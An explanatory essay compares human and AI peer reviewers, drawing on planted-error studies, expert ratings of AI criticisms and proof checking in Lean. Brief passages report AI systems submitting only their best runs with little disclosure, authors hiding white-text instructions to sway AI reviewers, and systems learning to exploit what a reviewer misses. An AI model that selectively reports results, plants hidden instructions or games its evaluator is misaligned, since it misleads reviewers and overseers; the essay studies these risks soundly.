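This task is harder than it sounds, even for people. The annotators saw each number in context, alongside its three most likely sources, and could also look through the other files. Two annotators agreed on 93.8% of the 48 numbers they both labelled. But when one annotator relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the earlier labels, only 75% of the labels matched. The FARS reviewers had to find the sources themselves while also judging the rest of the paper.

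Full records can also show what a paper leaves out. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 test called InnovationEval, in which AI systems trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result on each dataset, with little or no disclosure. A result chosen this way can match its own log exactly, so a reviewer needs the records of the other runs to see that it was one of many attempts.

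### Why the failure rates are not comparable

In *Into the Unknown*, a model failed 84% of the papers on integrity, while human reviewers flagged 27.9% of the FARS papers. These rates can't be used to estimate how many failures the human reviewers missed, because the papers came from different AI systems working on different tasks. FARS also checks the numbers in its drafts against its own records, so its papers may have contained fewer failures.

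The reviews also applied different standards. In *Into the Unknown*, one wrong statement about the number of repetitions could fail a paper. The FARS reviewers decided for themselves which problems deserved a flag, and often described a problem in their comments without flagging it. The model also had a list of specific questions and went through each paper four times. The human volunteers worked from a general checklist, and most papers had only one or two volunteers.

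To measure how many failures people miss, researchers would need one set of papers and one standard. The FARS papers would be a good starting point, because Analemma has published them with their records and nearly all the reviews. Specialists could take a random sample and spend several days on each paper, comparing every claim with the records and rerunning the code where necessary. They could also use a model to search for failures, provided that people confirmed each one. The researchers could then calculate the share of failures that the original reviewers caught, though this figure would probably be too high, because the specialists would miss some failures too.

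Planting flaws would help with that problem. Researchers could take papers whose claims had checked out and replace a result with the competing method's, or change nine repetitions to ten. They could then randomly assign new reviewers to receive the manuscript with or without its records, under the same time limit. The difference between the shares of planted flaws the two groups found would show how much the records help. Some reviewers should receive unaltered papers so that the researchers could also count false alarms.

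### Proofs that people read and proofs that machines check

Everything that makes a mathematical proof valid should be on the page or in work that it cites, so a careful expert can in principle check all of it without logs. But experts can still accept a wrong proof. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians ran an exercise called First Proof, in which they published ten questions from their own research and kept their answers encrypted for about a week. OpenAI tried the questions with an unreleased model and, after consulting experts, announced that at least six of the model's answers were probably correct. It later withdrew this assessment for one of the six in response to the organisers' comments and analysis by other mathematicians.

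One mistake in six answers is too little data to estimate an error rate, and the other five answers were still only probably correct. The conditions for finding mistakes were also unusually favourable, because the organisers already knew the answers, as Kirgis's judges knew their subject, and other mathematicians were examining the same ten problems. A proof that an AI system produces as one step in a longer project may have only one reader.

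A proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, can remove most of this risk. In Lean, a widely used example, the author has to write out the definitions, the theorem and the proof in full. A small core program then checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If it accepts the proof, a reader does not have to follow the argument, however long it is and whoever wrote it. The core program could still contain a bug, or the author could have added an assumption as an extra axiom, but Lean can list the axioms that a proof uses.

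People still have to judge whether the formal theorem means what its author claims. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that *a* − *b* is never negative, which is false for ordinary subtraction. It will also accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is divisible by 7, because no such number exists to serve as a counterexample. The problems in these examples are easy to spot, but a similar one in a long chain of definitions could go unnoticed.

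Checking the statement and its definitions usually takes much less work than checking the proof. The difference shrinks if the subject is new and an AI system has written hundreds of lines of definitions. People also have to decide whether the theorem is new and whether it matters.

For most of the research in these studies, a machine-checked proof would verify only part of the work. For example, it could show that a training method converges under certain assumptions, but someone would still have to check whether those assumptions hold for a real model and whether the reported experiments were run.

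## Human reviewers compared with AI reviewers, 2025–2026

Since 2025, several teams have compared language models with human reviewers. A model can at least read a paper and look for mistakes that no proof assistant can catch, such as a clinical trial that assigned its patients unfairly or an experiment that doesn't support its conclusion. People wrote most of the papers in these comparisons, so the results concern how well people check research in general and how much AI might help them.

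### The *BMJ* test, repeated with models

In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California posted a preprint called *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*. The team gave 15 language models the three papers in which Schroter and colleagues had planted errors for their 2008 study. Geekweek, a Polish technology site, reports that the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the errors, compared with 27% for the 607 human reviewers. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, found 94% and 86%, and even the weakest of the 15 found more than half. The models took between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes per review on average. (The human figure is slightly lower than the 29% to 33% that Schroter and colleagues reported for major errors, probably because it includes the minor ones.)

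Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told *Science* that the comparison is a little unfair to people because a model does not stop searching. Rust's team accepts that people may have scored lower because they stopped early, so the gap between 27% and 96% may reflect persistence as well as skill. Telling people to keep looking would probably not close the gap, since the readers of the stem cell trial report were told to search for discrepancies and still found very few.

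The models also had the benefit of current clinical trial guidelines, some of which were not yet in common use in 2008.

The 2008 study is well known, so its papers or descriptions of its errors may have been in the models' training data. Rust's team therefore planted the same 14 types of error in 58 trials from 2026, most of which came out after the models' training had ended. The models had no internet access, so they could not look up the originals. Claude Opus 5.5 found up to 99% of the errors in these papers, so it can't have depended on having memorized the earlier papers. It may still have learned from articles about the 2008 study which kinds of error to look for.

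Clinical trials also suit this kind of checking because they follow strict rules, and a broken rule is easier to spot than a flaw in an unusual argument.

Two models scored the reviews against a fixed answer key without knowing who had written them, according to a Russian news story, *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026). Both graders were Anthropic models, and so was the top-scoring reviewer. The fixed key left the graders little room to favour an Anthropic model, and OpenAI's best model scored only two points lower, so any bias would hardly affect the comparison with human reviewers.

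### What the false alarms would cost

The models also reported flaws in 14% to 29% of cases where the paper had no planted errors. Some of these reports may have been correct. Some of the unaltered papers came from leading journals such as *JAMA* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, but the models' most common objection was that the conclusions went further than the results, which can be a fair criticism of a published paper.

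Suppose that all of them were false alarms, that the rates apply to each type of error separately, and that one paper in ten contains a particular error. Among 1,000 papers, a model with a 96% hit rate would flag 96 of the 100 with the error. At a false alarm rate of 14%, it would also flag 126 of the 900 without it, so 43% of its flags would be correct. At 29%, it would flag 261 papers without the error, and 27% of its flags would be correct. People would still have to work out which flags were correct, but they would have 222 or 357 papers to check instead of 1,000.

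### Errors that break a paper's own argument

A year earlier, *FLAWS* (2025), by Xi, Rao and colleagues including Shah, had reported much lower scores on planted errors. The researchers took machine learning papers from ICML 2025, a major conference, and had a language model rewrite passages so that one of each paper's key claims no longer held. Filtering out trivial changes left 713 paper-error pairs. Five models then ranked the passages most likely to contain a serious error. The best, GPT 5, included the planted error in its top ten passages 39.1% of the time and in its top three 19.2% of the time. The worst, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included it in its top ten 19.8% of the time.

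Several differences between the studies could explain the gap between 39.1% and 96%. GPT 5 is about a year older than Claude Opus 5.5. The errors also differed. Biased randomisation breaks a rule that applies to every randomised trial, so a reviewer can check for it without following the rest of the paper. Errors in *FLAWS* break an argument that may appear in only one paper, and finding one requires understanding that argument.

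*FLAWS* also used stricter scoring. A model had to identify the passage that contained the error, whereas Rust's models only had to mention the error in a review. A model that noticed a contradiction in a *FLAWS* paper but blamed the wrong passage would have scored nothing. Running Claude Opus 5.5 on the *FLAWS* papers could show how much the newer models contributed.

Even when a ten-passage list in *FLAWS* includes the planted error, a person would still have to check the passages, because most of them would not contain it. Some of the others might contain natural flaws, though Xi and colleagues tried to make this less likely by using papers that had passed peer review.

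What reviewers find also depends on their instructions. Xi and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 struggled to find the flaws in 13 papers when asked for a general review, but did better when asked specifically for errors. Gupta and Pruthi's experts likewise found copying that ordinary reviewers had not been looking for.

### Natural errors, and errors that were not there

Planted errors may also be easier for models to find than natural ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son et al., 2025) collected 91 errors from 83 published papers, all serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model found about 21% of them. The study tested 2025 models, so the result is a poor guide to what newer ones can do.

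More recent projects have used AI to search for errors that nobody has yet confirmed. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes a study, led by Stanford researchers, that used an AI tool to count objective errors in NeurIPS papers, such as mistakes in formulas and calculations. The average count rose from 3.8 per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Human reviewers had accepted all of these papers, so they overlooked many errors if the tool's counts are accurate.

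*In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) gives an example of how a count of errors found by AI can go wrong. A widely shared post claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. The project had screened about 50,000 papers for problems such as plagiarism and examined 659 in detail. Durrett, a computer scientist, asked Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist, to look at some of the claims about papers he knew.

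The first alleged error was a paper's claim that its simulations matched observations of galaxies. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence. Claude's correction relied heavily on one calibration, which astronomers generally avoid using alone because it is uncertain.

Torrey checked only a few claims and did not choose them at random, so the error rate for the other claims can't be estimated from his comments. But his comments show the problem with publishing a model's complaints before an expert has checked them. As Durrett points out, experts ended up spending their time on the AI's mistakes.

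### Forty-five scientists judge the reviews

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) measured how often human and AI criticisms are right, using papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The 82 papers covered the physical, biological and health sciences, and 73 came from *Nature Communications*. The journals had published the original human reviews, and the pre-review manuscripts were available. Three AI reviewers, built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, read the same manuscripts. They could also open supplementary files and code and search the web, except for the publisher's sites, where they might have found the human reviews.

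Kim and colleagues split the reviews into 2,960 criticisms, and 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating the criticisms of papers in their own subfields. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct and rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2. For correct criticisms that were at least marginally significant, they also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The last column of the table gives the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported. The scientists also chose the best and worst human reviewers for each paper.

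| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms tended to be more important. GPT-5.2 scored higher than the best human on the combined measure (*p* = 0.009), while the other two models did not differ significantly from the best human.

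However, the combined measure favours short reviews. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper and averaged 4.2, so they had reason to leave out minor points. The human reviewers had no limit and averaged 8.8, including small corrections that help an author but lower the reviewer's percentage. The best human reviewers made 544 criticisms that met all three standards, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2, though both totals count some criticisms twice because two scientists rated them. A higher percentage of GPT-5.2's criticisms met the standards, but the best human gave the author about twice as many good criticisms per paper.

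The ratings are also opinions. Two scientists rating the same criticism agreed on whether it was correct 85.8% of the time, but they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance because they considered most criticisms correct. The scientists could presumably tell which criticisms came from an AI system, because they answered questions about the AI reviewers at the end. This may have biased their ratings for or against the AI reviewers.

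### What the AI reviewers got wrong

The scientists' comments explain many of the low ratings. They most often complained that an AI reviewer lacked knowledge of what was normal in the field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing everything needed to reproduce its analysis. The scientist replied that CERN, the European physics laboratory, keeps this information internal and that nobody expects authors to release it.

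This kind of mistake is hard to classify as a false alarm because the information was missing and someone outside the field might reasonably want it. Shen and colleagues similarly found that many disputed verdicts in code review depended on whether a real defect mattered.

In 37 of the 260 comments about weaknesses, the scientists described a simpler mistake, in which a reviewer reported that something was missing although the paper contained it. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of future air quality had ignored a known bias in climate models, but the paper devoted an equation and several lines of text to correcting it. Kim and colleagues suspect that the models lost track of details while working through many files.

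The AI reviewers did better at checks that take people a long time. They compared the submitted code with the text and found bugs and mismatches in several papers. One scientist was impressed and admitted to not doing this regularly because it would take too much time. Code checks are especially relevant to AI-written papers, since the worst errors in The AI Scientist-v2's arithmetic paper were visible only in its code.

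### How much each additional reviewer adds

If one reviewer misses most errors, using several could help. If each reviewer independently finds 27% of the errors, the human average in Rust's comparison, then *n* reviewers together would find 1 − 0.73<sup>*n*</sup> of them. That is about 61% for three reviewers and 79% for five.

Reviewers are not independent if they tend to notice the same errors. Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer has a 50% chance of finding each easy error and a 4% chance of finding each hard one. Each reviewer still finds 27% on average. But three reviewers would find 87.5% of the easy errors and 11.5% of the hard ones, or about 50% overall, and five would find only 58%. Most of the remaining errors are hard ones, which more reviewers of the same kind would probably miss too.

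Kim and colleagues report a real case with almost the same starting figure. A single AI reviewer raised 26.9% of the criticisms that a human reviewer had made. Three AI reviewers would together have raised about 61% if they had been independent, but they raised 46.3%, about as many as two independent reviewers would have. Part of the shortfall may be because some human criticisms were so particular to one person that no other reviewer was likely to repeat them. These figures measure agreement with human reviewers, who may have been wrong or missed errors.

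Kim and colleagues measured the overlap more directly by pairing every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. A pair matched if both criticisms were the same objection to the same part of the paper. About 3% of pairs from two human reviewers matched, compared with 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers. A language model identified the matches, and the team corrected the results for its estimated error rate.

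Some of this difference arises because the human reviews contained more criticisms. If two reviewers make the same four criticisms, four of the 16 possible pairs match, or 25%. If they make the same nine, only nine of 81 match, or 11%. With the average number of criticisms in this study, complete agreement would produce about 24% for AI reviewers and 11% for human ones. The AI reviewers came close to their maximum, while the human reviewers reached less than a third of theirs. The AI reviewers repeated each other much more than people did, but the sevenfold difference overstates how much more.

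A panel of both humans and AIs avoids some of the repetition. An AI reviewer raised 27.1% of a human reviewer's criticisms, and another human raised 25.8%, so adding one AI reviewer to a human panel should add about as much variety as adding a person. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and the scientists judged 81.8% of these correct. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should supplement human reviewers, not replace them.

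Letting one reviewer write more can also help. In an automated test based on the study, GPT-5.4 raised 26.6% of the best human criticisms when limited to five points and 42.3% when allowed up to 15, though it then made only about seven on average. Another model judged over 90% of its criticisms good under both limits, so by that model's standards, the longer reviews did not add many false alarms.

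### Reviews that readers prefer

King and Worthington compared complete reviews instead of separate criticisms and concluded more strongly that AI reviews are now better than human reviews at their best. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on academics' drafts before journal submission. Reviewers must read the entire paper and make constructive suggestions throughout, which reduces early stopping. Most academics who answered a survey rated the reviews they received as high or very high quality.

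The study covered 124 papers with 134 human reviews, written between 2019 and 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the same guidelines as the human reviewers and once with specially written instructions and web search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the human and AI reviews and, according to Times Higher Education, judged the AI review better in every pair. Three former journal editors also compared ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time.

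If each editor judged all ten pairs, 87% corresponds to 26 of 30 judgments, but these cover only ten pairs of reviews. If people had written the better review in a quarter of all pairs, a random sample of ten would contain at most one of those pairs nearly a quarter of the time. The editors' preferences are good evidence that the AI reviews usually make a better impression, but weak evidence that they almost always do.

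King told Times Higher Education that he and Worthington had expected to find good reasons to keep human reviewing, and that rapidPeer would now have to change what it does. This makes it less likely that they designed the study to favour AI.

Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, objects that the judges did not have the original papers and so may have preferred reviews for their form rather than their scholarship. A judge who has not read a paper may not notice when a perceptive-sounding review misdescribes it. King and Worthington themselves report that GPT-5.5 made its overall choice from the reviews alone. Musgrave also had Claude Opus 5.5 review the study, and its review criticized the conclusions as overstated.

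He goes too far in claiming that nothing in the study separated form from substance. King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to see whether the judge just preferred that style. They also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts and found that the AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and contained no invented sources.

This seems to conflict with the study of *Nature*-family papers, where the AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human. King and Worthington used a newer model and a different set of papers, which may explain the difference. The standard for judging whether a reviewer is wrong probably matters too. Checking a review against the manuscript can show that a supposedly missing calibration is there, but not that a demand makes no sense in particle physics, because the manuscript doesn't include what particle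 physicists consider normal.

### Preference and detection

Neither preference nor the accuracy of a review's claims measures the reviewer's hit rate, the share of a paper's errors that the reviewer finds. A review might contain only correct statements and still miss the error that invalidates the paper. King and Worthington had no list of the errors in the 124 papers, so they could not measure how many each reviewer missed. They also did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers.

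Readers can prefer a review for reasons unrelated to the errors it finds. Xi and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which people evaluating reviews gave too much weight to style relative to substance. Musgrave adds that a good review tells the editor which problems are important rather than listing every small one. A long, well-organised AI review could be judged more thorough than a shorter human review even if the human review had identified the decisive flaw.

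Two other comparisons that King and Worthington describe also disagree with each other. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated human, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing the source of each review. They rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. The studies used different measures and different models, which may both contribute to the disagreement.

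Rust's comparison is more useful here because the errors are known, but it also doesn't measure whether reviewers who find an error would reject the paper. The AI code reviewers, for example, accepted patches after describing defects in them.

### Deceiving an AI reviewer

The planted errors in these studies were not designed to manipulate the reviewer. A real author who wants a paper accepted can choose wording that a model is likely to favour, or hide an instruction to the model in white text that people will not see. Xi and colleagues cite research showing that authors can easily manipulate language models used as reviewers, and that the models favour papers by well-known researchers. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) describes AI as a possible solution to the crisis in peer review, but one with its own problems.

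Removing authors' names and hidden text would prevent the simplest tricks, but it would not help if a developer trained an AI system to write papers that an AI reviewer accepts. Wen's code model learned to pass two simple tests, and a system rewarded for a reviewer's approval could similarly learn to exploit whatever that reviewer tends to miss. A reviewer may therefore catch a much larger share of the errors planted in human-written papers than of the errors in papers written to gain its approval.

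### Whether AI help makes people more accurate

AI reviewers and human experts should work well together if the AI finds errors that people miss and the experts recognise the AI's mistakes. But the evidence that AI help changes people's reviews is much stronger than the evidence that it improves their decisions.

*Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) reports the largest randomised trial, run at ICLR 2025. An LLM system read human reviews and suggested improvements, for example where a comment was vague or a reviewer had misunderstood the paper. It offered feedback on more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews. About 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews, and researchers who did not know which version was which found the revised ones more informative.

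The random selection makes this good evidence that the feedback changed the reviews. But the system commented on the reviews and was not designed to search the papers for errors the reviewers had missed. A reviewer could follow every suggestion and write a clearer, more polite review that still overlooked a fatal flaw. The trial also had no ground truth about which papers were sound, so it could not show whether reviewers accepted fewer unsound ones.

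The following year, another AI conference, AAAI-26, gave its reviewers more direct help. According to King and Worthington, all 22,977 papers that went to full review received a clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. This showed that a conference can produce AI reviews on that scale. But because every paper received one, the conference had no comparison group for testing whether the AI reviews improved decisions.

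Authors report some benefits from using AI before they submit a paper. Qazinform reports that, of 733 researchers surveyed after submitting to ICML 2026, 35% said Google's Paper Assistant Tool had identified errors in their manuscripts and 31% said its feedback had led them to run more experiments. Authors are well placed to confirm an error because they know their own data and code, but an author who wants to hide an error has no reason to report it. The survey also does not show how many errors the tool missed or how much time authors spent on false alarms.

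OpenAI's experiments with CriticGPT are still among the closest to a test of accuracy. The critic made contractors' critiques more complete, but an early version did not significantly help them pick out correct programs.

A similar experiment with papers could settle the matter. Researchers would plant one decisive error in some papers and leave others unaltered, then randomly assign reviewers to work with or without an AI review. They would include some AI reviews that miss the planted error or report one that does not exist, because a reviewer who trusts the model may do worse in those cases than one working alone. They would then compare how many unsound papers each group accepted and how many sound ones it rejected, regardless of whether reviewers found the AI reviews helpful.
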